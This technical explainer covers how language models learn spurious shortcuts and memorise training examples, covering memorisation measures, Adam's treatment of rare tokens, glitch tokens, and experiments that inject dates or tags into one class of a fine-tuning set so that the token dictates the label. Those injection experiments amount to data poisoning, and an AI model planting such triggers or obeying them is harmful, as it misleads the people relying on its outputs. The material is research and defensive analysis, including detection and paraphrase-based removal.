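# Spurious shortcut features and the memorisation of single training examples in language models

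## What shortcut features and memorised examples are

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule, learned from training data, that relies on a feature with no real bearing on the task. A model has memorised a training example when its weights hold information about that particular example beyond what the general pattern of the data explains. Language models do both, and small pieces of text often play a part. A rare token, a string that recurs many times or a formatting marker such as an HTML tag can change a model's output far more than its meaning warrants, and sometimes it also makes the model reproduce the training text in which it occurred.

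### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks a next token, appends it and repeats. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

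Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a token given a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits.

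For each batch of training text, the training software computes a gradient, which shows for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this gradient step many times. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as example conversations or labelled film reviews.

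Gradient descent does not separate good grounds for a prediction from bad ones. If a coincidence in the data lowers the loss, gradient steps will strengthen the model's reliance on it, just as they would for a rule of grammar.

### Shortcuts and spurious features

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was a simple statistical model that counts words and gives each one a weight. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "spielberg". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name is associated with praise even though it doesn't express any. The name of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than the word "failure".

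The reviewer's sentiment is the core feature here, the property of the input that determines the target. The director's name is a spurious feature because it correlates with the target in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier that relies on the name has learned a shortcut.

Wang and Culotta distinguished spurious words from genuine ones by asking what happens when a word is replaced with another. In their data, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" opened a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" opened a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" had a close match with "kevin" in the same position, and both were positive, which suggests that "spielberg" is spurious. Real datasets often lack a good match, so human annotators made the final judgement on which words were spurious. Two of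 them agreed on 96% of the words.

Shortcuts are easy to miss because they usually work. If the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, Spielberg's name predicts praise in both, and the classifier scores well. A negative review that mentions Spielberg is a minority example, one in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. Accuracy on such examples can be poor even when average accuracy is high.

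Larger neural models also rely on shortcut features. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found that RoBERTa, an earlier language model, placed "Spielberg" among words that genuinely signal a positive review in its internal representation after it was fine-tuned on reviews. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) describes an older result on BERT, a similar model, which came within three points of the human baseline by using the word "not" as a cue. BERT's performance fell to chance when researchers removed such cues from the data.

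*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software that picks an algorithm for a given problem, gives a stricter definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but carries none once the model is in use. This definition leaves out some cases that most people would include. For example, if the sentiment words determined every label in the training set, "Spielberg" would add no information and so would not count as spurious, although a classifier could still rely on it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed definition.

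In a model that generates text, the target is the next token rather than a separate label. A spurious feature is therefore something in the preceding text that happened to go with a certain continuation in training, and a shortcut is the model's tendency to produce that continuation whenever the feature appears.

### Three measures of memorisation

Memorisation is harder to define, because a model can produce a training text without having stored it. Experiments on language models use three main measures, which address this problem in different ways.

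Extraction is the most direct definition of memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly, under greedy decoding, when prompted with k tokens that come immediately before it in the training data. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. In the paper's experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, about 25 words.

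Some continuations are easy to guess, so a model can produce them without having memorised them. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them correctly, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the data. The problem is worse for shorter strings. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and on comparable passages from after it. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the later passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be text the model would have guessed anyway. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

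Extraction tests also miss some memorised text. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B completes a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* correctly except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, and the strict test counts this as a failure. More generally, a model can give a training passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text and still almost never produce it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the matched comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* supported a claim of memorisation for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

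Counterfactual memorisation compares models that trained on an example with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the model's performance on x, which Zhang and colleagues measured as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. A score of 0.6 means that including x in the training set raises accuracy on x by 60 percentage points.

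Estimating this requires many models. For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. A templated notice about stock options, one of many that differ only in the company and the figures, scored 0.04, because models that weren't trained on that notice were trained on others like it.

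The third measure counts bits. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because a good code gives short descriptions to probable strings. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define the unintended memorisation of x as

H(x | R) − H(x | R, T)

where T is the trained model under study, R is a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data, and H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x with the help of the models named after the bar. The difference is what T saves beyond what R already saves. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities. If R gives a passage a probability of 2 to the power −60 and T gives it 2 to the power −20, the description shrinks from 60 bits to 20, and T holds 40 bits of unintended memorisation. If T predicts the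 passage no better than R does, the figure is zero.

This measure can detect memorisation too weak for extraction to reveal, and the texts with the rarest words scored as the most memorised. In some of Morris and colleagues' models, a simple test on the loss distinguished training passages from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, although the models reproduced none of the passages.

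### Where the measures disagree

An example from Morris and colleagues shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a training text reads "What is 2 to the power 100?", followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that returns the digits when given the question passes the extraction test, but a capable model can work out the answer without having seen that text. If the reference model can do so, it already gives the digits a high probability, so the trained model saves few bits and unintended memorisation is close to zero. Counterfactual memorisation is also low if the models trained without the text can do the calculation. Both scores depend on the abilities of the comparison models, and could be high for the same text if those models were too weak to do the arithmetic.

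Two measures of memorisation can even rank the same strings in opposite orders. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained the model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and followed three that occurred with different frequencies. They first used a measure similar to extraction, which counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold. The most frequent string crossed the threshold after 6 passes through the data, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. A counterfactual measure reversed the order, with the rarest string memorised first. The frequent string shared more of its grammar with the rest of the data, so a model could learn to predict it well without seeing it, and including it in training made less difference. The order depended on the language, though,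 and one of their other experiments was an exception.

Whether frequent or rare text is "memorised more" depends on how memorisation is measured. In Zhang and colleagues' data, counterfactual memorisation scores fell as the number of near-copies rose, whereas duplication makes text more likely to be extracted.

### Relying on a shortcut and storing an example

Researchers have also used the word "memorisation" for shortcuts. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, distinguish "heuristic memorization", in which a network learns a spurious feature, from "example-level memorization", in which it learns individual examples and their labels. They illustrate the difference with a small synthetic task, separating points on two concentric circles. When they added a feature whose sign matched the label, the network learned that feature and its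 neurons' responses were very similar. When they shuffled the labels instead, there was no rule to find, so the network could fit the data only point by point, and its neurons' responses differed far more from one another. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of language models, equates heuristic memorization with shortcut learning and deals only with the storage of examples.

If hundreds of positive reviews mention Spielberg, a classifier may learn to use his name as a shortcut. Removing one of those reviews hardly changes the classifier, and the shortcut affects every new review that contains the name. A memorised phone number depends on the few documents that contain it, perhaps only one, and mainly affects how the model continues that text. One model can have both shortcuts and memorised examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*,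 Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) experimented with image classifiers and synthetic data. They found that large models used the spurious feature for most examples and memorised the minority examples for which that feature gave the wrong answer.

Shortcut features and memorised examples overlap when the spurious feature is rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe an image classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier became more likely to label any picture with a pink background "Tony Blair". This is a shortcut, because it applies to new pictures of other people, but it is also information about one training picture, which an outsider could use to infer that the picture was in the training set. In their own tests, also on image classifiers, they found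 that one to three marked images among 50,000 or more could be enough for a network to associate the mark with a class. Hartley (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, likewise found that image classifiers memorise features that occur only once.

The same could happen in text. If only one review in the training set names an obscure director, any weight the classifier gives the name comes from that review alone, and it will still affect how the classifier scores later reviews that contain the name.

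### Four proposed causes

Four properties could explain why a small feature gains so much influence over a model, or ties it to particular training examples:

- Distinctiveness is how far a feature or example stands out from the rest of the training data; the proposal is that a model has to store separately what it cannot predict from other examples.
- Frequency is how many times a token, pattern or whole sequence occurs in training, and each occurrence gives the optimiser another chance to strengthen the association.
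- Predictive reliability is how consistently the feature goes with the target, which sets how much the loss falls if the model relies on it.
- Update size is how far the optimiser moves the relevant weights when the feature occurs, so that with large enough updates a few occurrences might do the work of many.

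## How large an update a rare token receives

Update size is the easiest of the four proposed causes to calculate, because it follows from the optimiser's formula. Most language models are trained with the Adam optimiser or a close variant, and Adam handles rare tokens very differently than plain gradient descent does.

### How Adam sets the size of a step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, changes each weight by its gradient times the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. If the gradient is a thousand times smaller, the weight changes a thousand times less.

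Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, removed most of this dependence on the gradient's size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g, and a running average v of their squares. At every step it updates both averages and then moves the weight:

m = β1 × (old m) + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × (old v) + (1 − β2) × g²

change in weight = − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The settings β1 and β2, both between 0 and 1, determine how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Kingma and Ba suggested 0.9 and 0.999, but language-model developers often lower β2 to 0.95. The constant ε, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training.

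Because √v measures the recent size of the gradient, the ratio m/√v depends on how consistent recent gradients are and hardly at all on their size. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m and √v would both be 100 times larger and the step would stay the same. A weight that gets the same gradient at every step moves by the learning rate each time. If its gradients keep changing sign, they cancel in m but not in v, and the weight barely moves.

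### One appearance after a long absence

The first layer of a language model holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's input embedding. Each number, or coordinate, is a weight. A row receives a gradient only when its token is in the current batch, so a rare token's row goes long stretches without one, and both averages for each of its weights decay towards zero.

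Suppose the token then appears in one batch and gives some coordinate a gradient g. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, m becomes 0.1g and v becomes 0.05g². The first step is therefore (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) = 0.1/0.224 = 0.447 learning rates, whatever the size of g.

The coordinate keeps changing in later steps that don't contain the token. Each of these steps multiplies m by β1 = 0.9 and √v by √β2 = √0.95 ≈ 0.975, so each update is β1/√β2 ≈ 0.923 times the previous one.

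| Step, counting the appearance as 1 | m | √v | Movement, in learning rates | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100g | 0.224g | 0.447 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.090g | 0.218g | 0.413 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.081g | 0.212g | 0.381 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.039g | 0.178g | 0.218 | 3.21 |
| 30 | 0.005g | 0.106g | 0.044 | 5.30 |

After a single appearance, the total movement of every coordinate approaches 0.447/(1 − 0.923), or about 5.8 learning rates, whether its gradient was large or tiny. More than nine tenths of this movement happens in steps when the token is absent. A token that appears in every batch with the same gradient moves one learning rate per appearance. With β2 at 0.999, the rare token's first step is 3.16 learning rates and the total is about 32.

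The calculation assumes that the model is untied, with separate embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. A tied model uses one row for both, and that row receives a gradient at every step. The calculation also assumes no gradient between appearances, no weight decay (which shrinks weights slightly at each step), a steady learning rate and an ε far smaller than √v. If the token appears again while v is still high, the second appearance moves its embedding less.

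The first-step result is consistent with the original Adam paper. Kingma and Ba give an upper limit of (1 − β1)/√(1 − β2) learning rates when 1 − β1 is larger than √(1 − β2), and note that a step reaches it only if all earlier gradients were zero. The inequality holds for β2 = 0.999 but not for β2 = 0.95, where their limit is one learning rate and the exact value, 0.447, is below it.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, an update of 5.8 learning rates moves each coordinate by about 0.0017. If the coordinates started out with a typical size of 0.02, a common choice, about a dozen well-separated appearances that all pushed the same way could shift the row by as much as its starting size. Updates from unrelated contexts would partly cancel. But when the token appears in only one passage, the update rule gives full weight to whatever was peculiar to that passage, because a coordinate with a faint,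 accidental gradient moves as far as one with a strong gradient.

### Rare tokens under gradient descent and under Adam

A model also has to learn to predict rare tokens. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, once with Adam and once with SGD. They sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text. Adam lowered the loss on all ten groups. SGD made little or no progress on the rare ones, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training.

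A simplified calculation from the same paper shows why. Each token has its own weight, and the weight's gradient is scaled by the token's frequency. At each step, SGD multiplies the error on a token by (1 − learning rate × frequency). With a learning rate of 1, a token that makes up half the data halves its error in one step, while a token with a frequency of one in 10,000 needs about 6,900 steps to do the same. A much higher learning rate would make training unstable for the frequent token. Adam divides out the frequency, so the error on both tokens falls at a similar speed.

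Rare words matter for the average loss because there are many of them. The frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law), so rare words together make up a large share of any text.

To check that frequency was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the effect in image classifiers. They started with the ten classes of handwritten digits, which have about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by putting a small barcode on existing digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, although they accounted for half the data. When the network trained on the barcoded images alone, where every class was equally rare, gradient descent fitted them within 200 steps. The slow progress was therefore due to the imbalance between classes, rather than the barcodes or the small number of examples.

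SGD learns rare tokens slowly. In a small linear model, Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent eventually fitted every class, and that class imbalance did no harm when the inputs had almost nothing in common. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) later analysed a simple model of word pairs theoretically and found that gradient descent performs poorly as the vocabulary grows.

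Later experiments weakened the broader claim that word frequencies explain Adam's advantage. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that well-tuned SGD with momentum (a running average of gradients, like Adam's m) can perform about as well as Adam on language models when batches are small. Since rare tokens make up so much of the text, SGD cannot have left most of them unlearned in those runs. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found that Adam still outperformed SGD on human DNA, which had a vocabulary of only five tokens with nearly equal frequencies. On an image dataset with very uneven classes, SGD could beat Adam. Larger batches favoured Adam in all their settings. The 2024 result therefore holds for large-batch training, and frequency is only one reason for the gap.

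Adam does not equalise the learning of rare and frequent tokens either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, using Adam with β2 = 0.95. The rarer the token, the later its loss tended to drop. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tested artificial facts of very uneven frequency and found a persistent gap between common and rare facts under Adam. Models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, learned the rare facts much faster.

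### Where a rare token's probability settles

Adam can also leave a rare token with too low a probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses this effect in the model's output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

A token's logit gets a gradient at every step, unlike its input embedding. If the model gives the token probability p and some other token comes next, the gradient is p, which pushes the logit down slightly. If the token itself comes next, the gradient is p − 1, which pushes the logit up strongly.

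If a token appears once every 100 batches, and each batch has 1,000 tokens, its frequency is one in 100,000. If the model already predicts it with exactly that probability, the average gradient in the batch containing the token pushes the probability up 99 times as strongly as the average gradient in each of the other 99 batches pushes it down. SGD adds these updates, so they cancel and the probability stays the same overall.

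Adam divides each push by √v, which is largest just after the token appears. For simplicity, Kar first studied RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients (β1 = 0). With β2 = 0.95, dividing by √v reduces the upward push to about 4.5 learning rates. The first downward pushes are tiny, but they grow as √v decays. Over the 99 steps they add up to nearly 20 learning rates, so the logit falls overall. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (Kim, 2026) describes in general terms how the square of a rare large gradient stays in v for many steps and slows progress.

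As p falls, the downward pushes shrink relative to the upward one, until the two balance at a probability below the true frequency. How far below depends mainly on

κ = (1 − β2) / (q × B)

where q is the token's frequency and B is the number of tokens in a batch. This compares the average gap between appearances with the time v takes to fade, about 1/(1 − β2) steps. For long, regular gaps, Kar proved that the ratio of the predicted probability to the true frequency approaches

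κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

The ratio is 0.975 at κ = 0.1, 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 (the token in the example) and 0.03 at κ = 10. A lower learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

Kar tested the formula in a unigram model, which ignores context and learns a single logit for each of 5,000 tokens. When tokens arrived at random, the bias for the rarest was larger than predicted. Near κ = 5, RMSProp gave them about 3% of their true frequency, whereas the formula predicts 22%. Random arrival produces some very long gaps, which add disproportionately to the bias. For κ between about 0.2 and 1, there was a slight bias in the other direction. SGD stayed close to the true frequencies throughout.

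The second test used a small language model trained on artificial text whose true probabilities Kar knew. With Adam at β2 = 0.95, the model gave tokens that appeared less than once in 20 batches probabilities that averaged about 7% of their frequency (a geometric mean). The average was 94% with β2 = 0.999 and 80% with SGD, and Kar attributes SGD's shortfall to unfinished training. SGD came closest to the true distribution overall. Its KL divergence, which measures the mismatch, was 0.09, compared with 0.23 for Adam at β2 = 0.95. Kar did not work out how much of this difference came from rare tokens.

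Nobody has yet measured this bias in a large language model, but one of its ingredients occurs there. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained existing models on new text, such as Korean or code, in which many tokens of the old vocabulary hardly occurred. Those tokens received small downward pushes step after step, and because the pushes all had the same direction, Adam turned them into full-sized updates. Across five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, mostly those of such tokens, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting of earlier abilities. Raising ε for the output layer alone, which damps updates where √v is tiny, prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings with models of up to 12 billion weights. It did not help in an eighth setting, where training had collapsed. Han and colleagues measured forgetting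 rather than the probability of rare tokens, so their results support Kar's mechanism but do not confirm the size of its effect.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Kunstner and colleagues measured how quickly the loss on rare tokens falls, and Kar calculated the probability these tokens end up with. The loss on a rare token can fall faster under Adam than under SGD, yet the token's probability can still settle too low. Kar calls the two results complementary.

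The two results also apply to different batch sizes. A batch in the GPT-2 experiment held about half a million tokens, so a token that made up one in 100,000 appeared about five times in each. Its gradient already combined the upward and downward pushes before Adam scaled it, so Adam only enlarged a small gradient that pointed the right way. At the default β2 of 0.999, κ would exceed 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 500 million. Kar's bias arises only when most batches lack the token, because the upward and downward pushes then fall on separate steps and Adam scales them by different amounts.

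Large-scale pretraining should therefore show little of this effect. With four million tokens in a batch and β2 = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, as in some fine-tuning, the threshold is one in 82,000, and a substantial part of the vocabulary can be rarer than that.

The worked example concerned input embeddings, which receive no downward updates while the token is absent. In a model with untied input and output embeddings, a rare token could therefore become a strong cue in a prompt even though the model seldom produces it.

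### Tokens that stay almost untrained

Some tokens are so rare that they hardly get any updates. Developers usually build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, before training the model, and often from different data. A string can be common enough in the tokeniser's data to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers call these glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text.

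Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in more than 20 open models. In untied models, they looked for input embeddings with unusually small values, because if a token never appears in training, only weight decay changes its embedding, and weight decay shrinks it. They then asked each model to repeat the candidate tokens, using prompts that work for ordinary tokens, and counted a candidate as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

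The mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's mattered more than the model's size. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokeniser on different data, had 200 confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX, a larger model whose tokeniser came from its own training data, had 10. For the code model StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo traced several long glitch tokens to a single document that repeated a string of dummy text to show how long a Java variable name can be. That repetition was enough to create the tokens, which then hardly ever appeared in the model's training data.

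Tokens that never occur in training all receive nearly the same updates lowering their scores, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo measured how close every token's output embedding was to that direction. In OLMo, an open model with public training data, closeness tracked how often a token had occurred, from almost absent tokens to the most common ones. The embeddings therefore contain a direction that marks rarity, which may help the model avoid tokens that are almost never correct.

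A glitch token can derail a model's output without the model having learned to associate it with anything. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often could not repeat such tokens, and instead produced made-up strings or fell into repetition. Each appearance of a rare token can have a larger effect, but the model can learn an association only if the token appears in training and its appearances support the same continuation. Common tokens can have the strongest effect on a model's weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of tokens that dominated parts of the output layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributed them to over-representation in the training data.

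## One injected token in a fine-tuning set

Researchers can create a spurious feature on purpose by adding a meaningless token to the training texts of one class. They then fine-tune a model on these texts and check whether the token decides the answer. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *LoRA Users Beware* with dates, country names and HTML tags. One of their financial sentences, whose label they left unchanged, begins "We are adjusting to the 2014-09-25 present situation".

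### Measuring what a token reveals about the label

Mateos Salles and colleagues define a spurious token by its conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the class remains when all one knows is that the text contains the token:

H(y | t) = − Σ p(y | t) × log2 p(y | t)

Here p(y | t) is the share of texts containing token t that belong to class y, and the sum runs over the classes. With two classes, the entropy is 1 bit if the texts containing t are split evenly between them, and 0 if they all belong to one. A token counts as spurious if its conditional entropy is far lower than that of the other tokens.

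Suppose a training set has 100 positive and 100 negative film reviews, and someone adds a date to 50 of the positive ones:

| Token | Positive reviews with it | Negative reviews with it | Conditional entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| "great" | 30 | 10 | 0.81 |
| "boring" | 4 | 16 | 0.72 |
| "2014-09-25" | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For "great", the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is −(0.75 × log2 0.75 + 0.25 × log2 0.25) = 0.81.

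In the four real datasets that Mateos Salles and colleagues used, few if any tokens had low entropy before the injection. They left out tokens found in fewer than 50 texts, because a word that occurs only once always has zero entropy. The formula also does not account for meaning, so "masterpiece" could score as low as the date. For this reason, they focus on tokens irrelevant to the task.

Entropy does not show how many texts contain the token, which affects how well the token alone predicts the label. In the invented dataset, the rule "positive if there is a date, otherwise negative" gets 150 of the 200 reviews right. To do better, a model has to use the content of the other 50. If all 100 positive reviews had a date, the rule would get all 200 right, and the content would add nothing.

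### What one date did to film reviews

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, then B is 1,000 × r and A is r × 1,000. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Rank 1 means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million, and rank 64 means training 128,000.

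The main experiments used six models with 22 million to 8 billion weights and four datasets: IMDB film reviews, financial news, common-sense questions and short biographies. Mateos Salles and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 64 and injected items into 0 to 100% of the chosen class's texts. They added either one item or enough to equal 5% or 10% of the text's length, at the beginning, at the end or in random places.

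A single item is not always a single token. Many tokenisers split a date into several, and an HTML tag often came with its closing tag. The date also usually differed from text to text, as Mateos Salles (2026) explains in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that continues this work. So the models learned to react to dates in general, although using the same date throughout also produced the effect.

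The most striking result comes from IMDB, with rank 64 and one date in every training review of one class. The researchers then put a date in all 25,000 test reviews, half of which are positive, and counted the predictions:

| Training data | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| No injected dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every negative review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every positive review | 512 | 24,488 |

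The date determined the label of about 98% of the reviews, regardless of their content. This is the extreme case because the date alone separated the two classes during training.

In many other runs, only half of the class's texts received an injection. Mateos Salles and colleagues compared accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on a test set with the same injections as the training data. If the model does better on the second set, it is using the injected token. They call the gap between the two accuracies "accuracy degradation", although with a single token, accuracy on clean texts hardly changed.

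Some of the gaps look small but are close to the largest possible. A token in half of one class's texts can only correct errors the model would otherwise make on those texts. Accuracy here is an average over the classes, so the gap cannot exceed about 25 percentage points with two classes, or 10 with five. On the common-sense questions, which have five possible answers, the smallest model had a gap of 10.04 points at ranks 16 and 32, practically the maximum.

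### Why a higher rank can help or hurt

The effect of rank depended on how much the researchers injected. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for a Snowflake model with 335 million weights on IMDB, with injections in half of one class:

| Injection | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
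| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of the text | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of the text | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of the text | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

A higher rank increased the model's reliance on a single injected country name or tag, but not on a single injected date. With many injected tokens, a higher rank reduced the model's reliance on them.

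Mateos Salles explains this as a competition between two kinds of change to the model. Injected tokens all shift the model's internal representation in much the same direction, so even a rank-1 update can capture the shift. Sentiment takes many forms and needs many directions, so a higher-rank update can represent it better. On this account, if the token is faint but highly predictive, relying on it is enough to lower the training loss, and extra rank only strengthens the shortcut. If the injected tokens are strong and common, the shortcut leaves part of the data unexplained, and a higher rank lets the model learn sentiment as well. Mateos Salles does not present this as a formal proof.

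One step in the argument is doubtful, because half of the class's texts had an injection in both settings, so the shortcut explained the same share of the labels whether a text contained one date or twenty. At rank 64 all six gaps are between 2.8 and 4.3 points, and the large differences are at rank 1. These results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a rank-1 update has room for little more than one rule. A single country name may be too weak a signal to become that rule, whereas tokens that make up a tenth of the text are easy to detect.

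Training time also accounts for much of the difference. With many injected dates, the smallest model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000. At rank 64 it fell from 7.0 to 4.3, so most of the higher rank's advantage disappeared.

A smaller gap does not prove robustness either. A model that classifies clean reviews more accurately makes fewer errors for the token to correct, but its predictions may still follow a token that points to the wrong class. The model in the IMDB counts had rank 64, and a single date determined almost all of its predictions.

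Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, has the same weakness as LoRA, with gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points on IMDB. Mistral Small, a much larger model with 24 billion weights, still had a gap of 12.3 points under LoRA.

### Finding and removing injected tokens

Computing conditional entropies for the training data will reveal a fixed string that occurs in many texts of only one class. This method fails when every text has a different date, because each date is too rare to stand out. Mateos Salles and colleagues therefore also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each token of a text. The entropy of these weights is low if most of the attention goes to a few tokens.

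In their smallest model at rank 1, attention had an entropy of 6.63 in a review with one injected date and 7.58 in a review without one. At rank 64 the figures were 7.05 and 7.62. They suggest checking a dataset for spurious tokens if one class's attention entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's. But their published examples compare two different reviews, and the one without a date is much longer. Attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text, which raises its entropy with or without a shortcut.

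Grammar-correction software left 70% to 95% of the injected words in the training texts, depending on the tool and the word, probably because a name or a number is not a grammatical error in itself.

Paraphrasing worked better. When Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B rewrote the training reviews, between 3% and 21% of the injected tokens survived. A classifier trained on the original injected reviews mislabelled 50.1% of test reviews when the researchers added a token. A token with complete control over the label would produce about this error rate, since half of the reviews already belong to the class it indicates. Paraphrasing reduced the rate to 18.8%. The remaining errors could be mostly ordinary mistakes, because the same type of classifier mislabelled about 20% of reviews when no injection was involved.

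Paraphrasing failed to remove the injected word when the model treated it as part of the review's content. One review of a film biography ended with the injected word "Argentina", and the paraphrase described a "biographical movie about Argentina". In eight setups where more than 75% of the injected words survived paraphrasing, adding the opposite class's word at test time changed between 62% and 85% of the predictions.

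### How reliably the token predicts the label

Predictive reliability is one of the four proposed causes of a small feature's influence, and the researchers deliberately made it very high by adding tokens to only one class. Natural occurrences of a token could still weaken the association, which may explain why a single date had a much larger effect at rank 1 than a country name or an HTML tag. IMDB reviews of both classes already contain line-break tags and occasional country names, but seldom a date in the form 2014-09-25.

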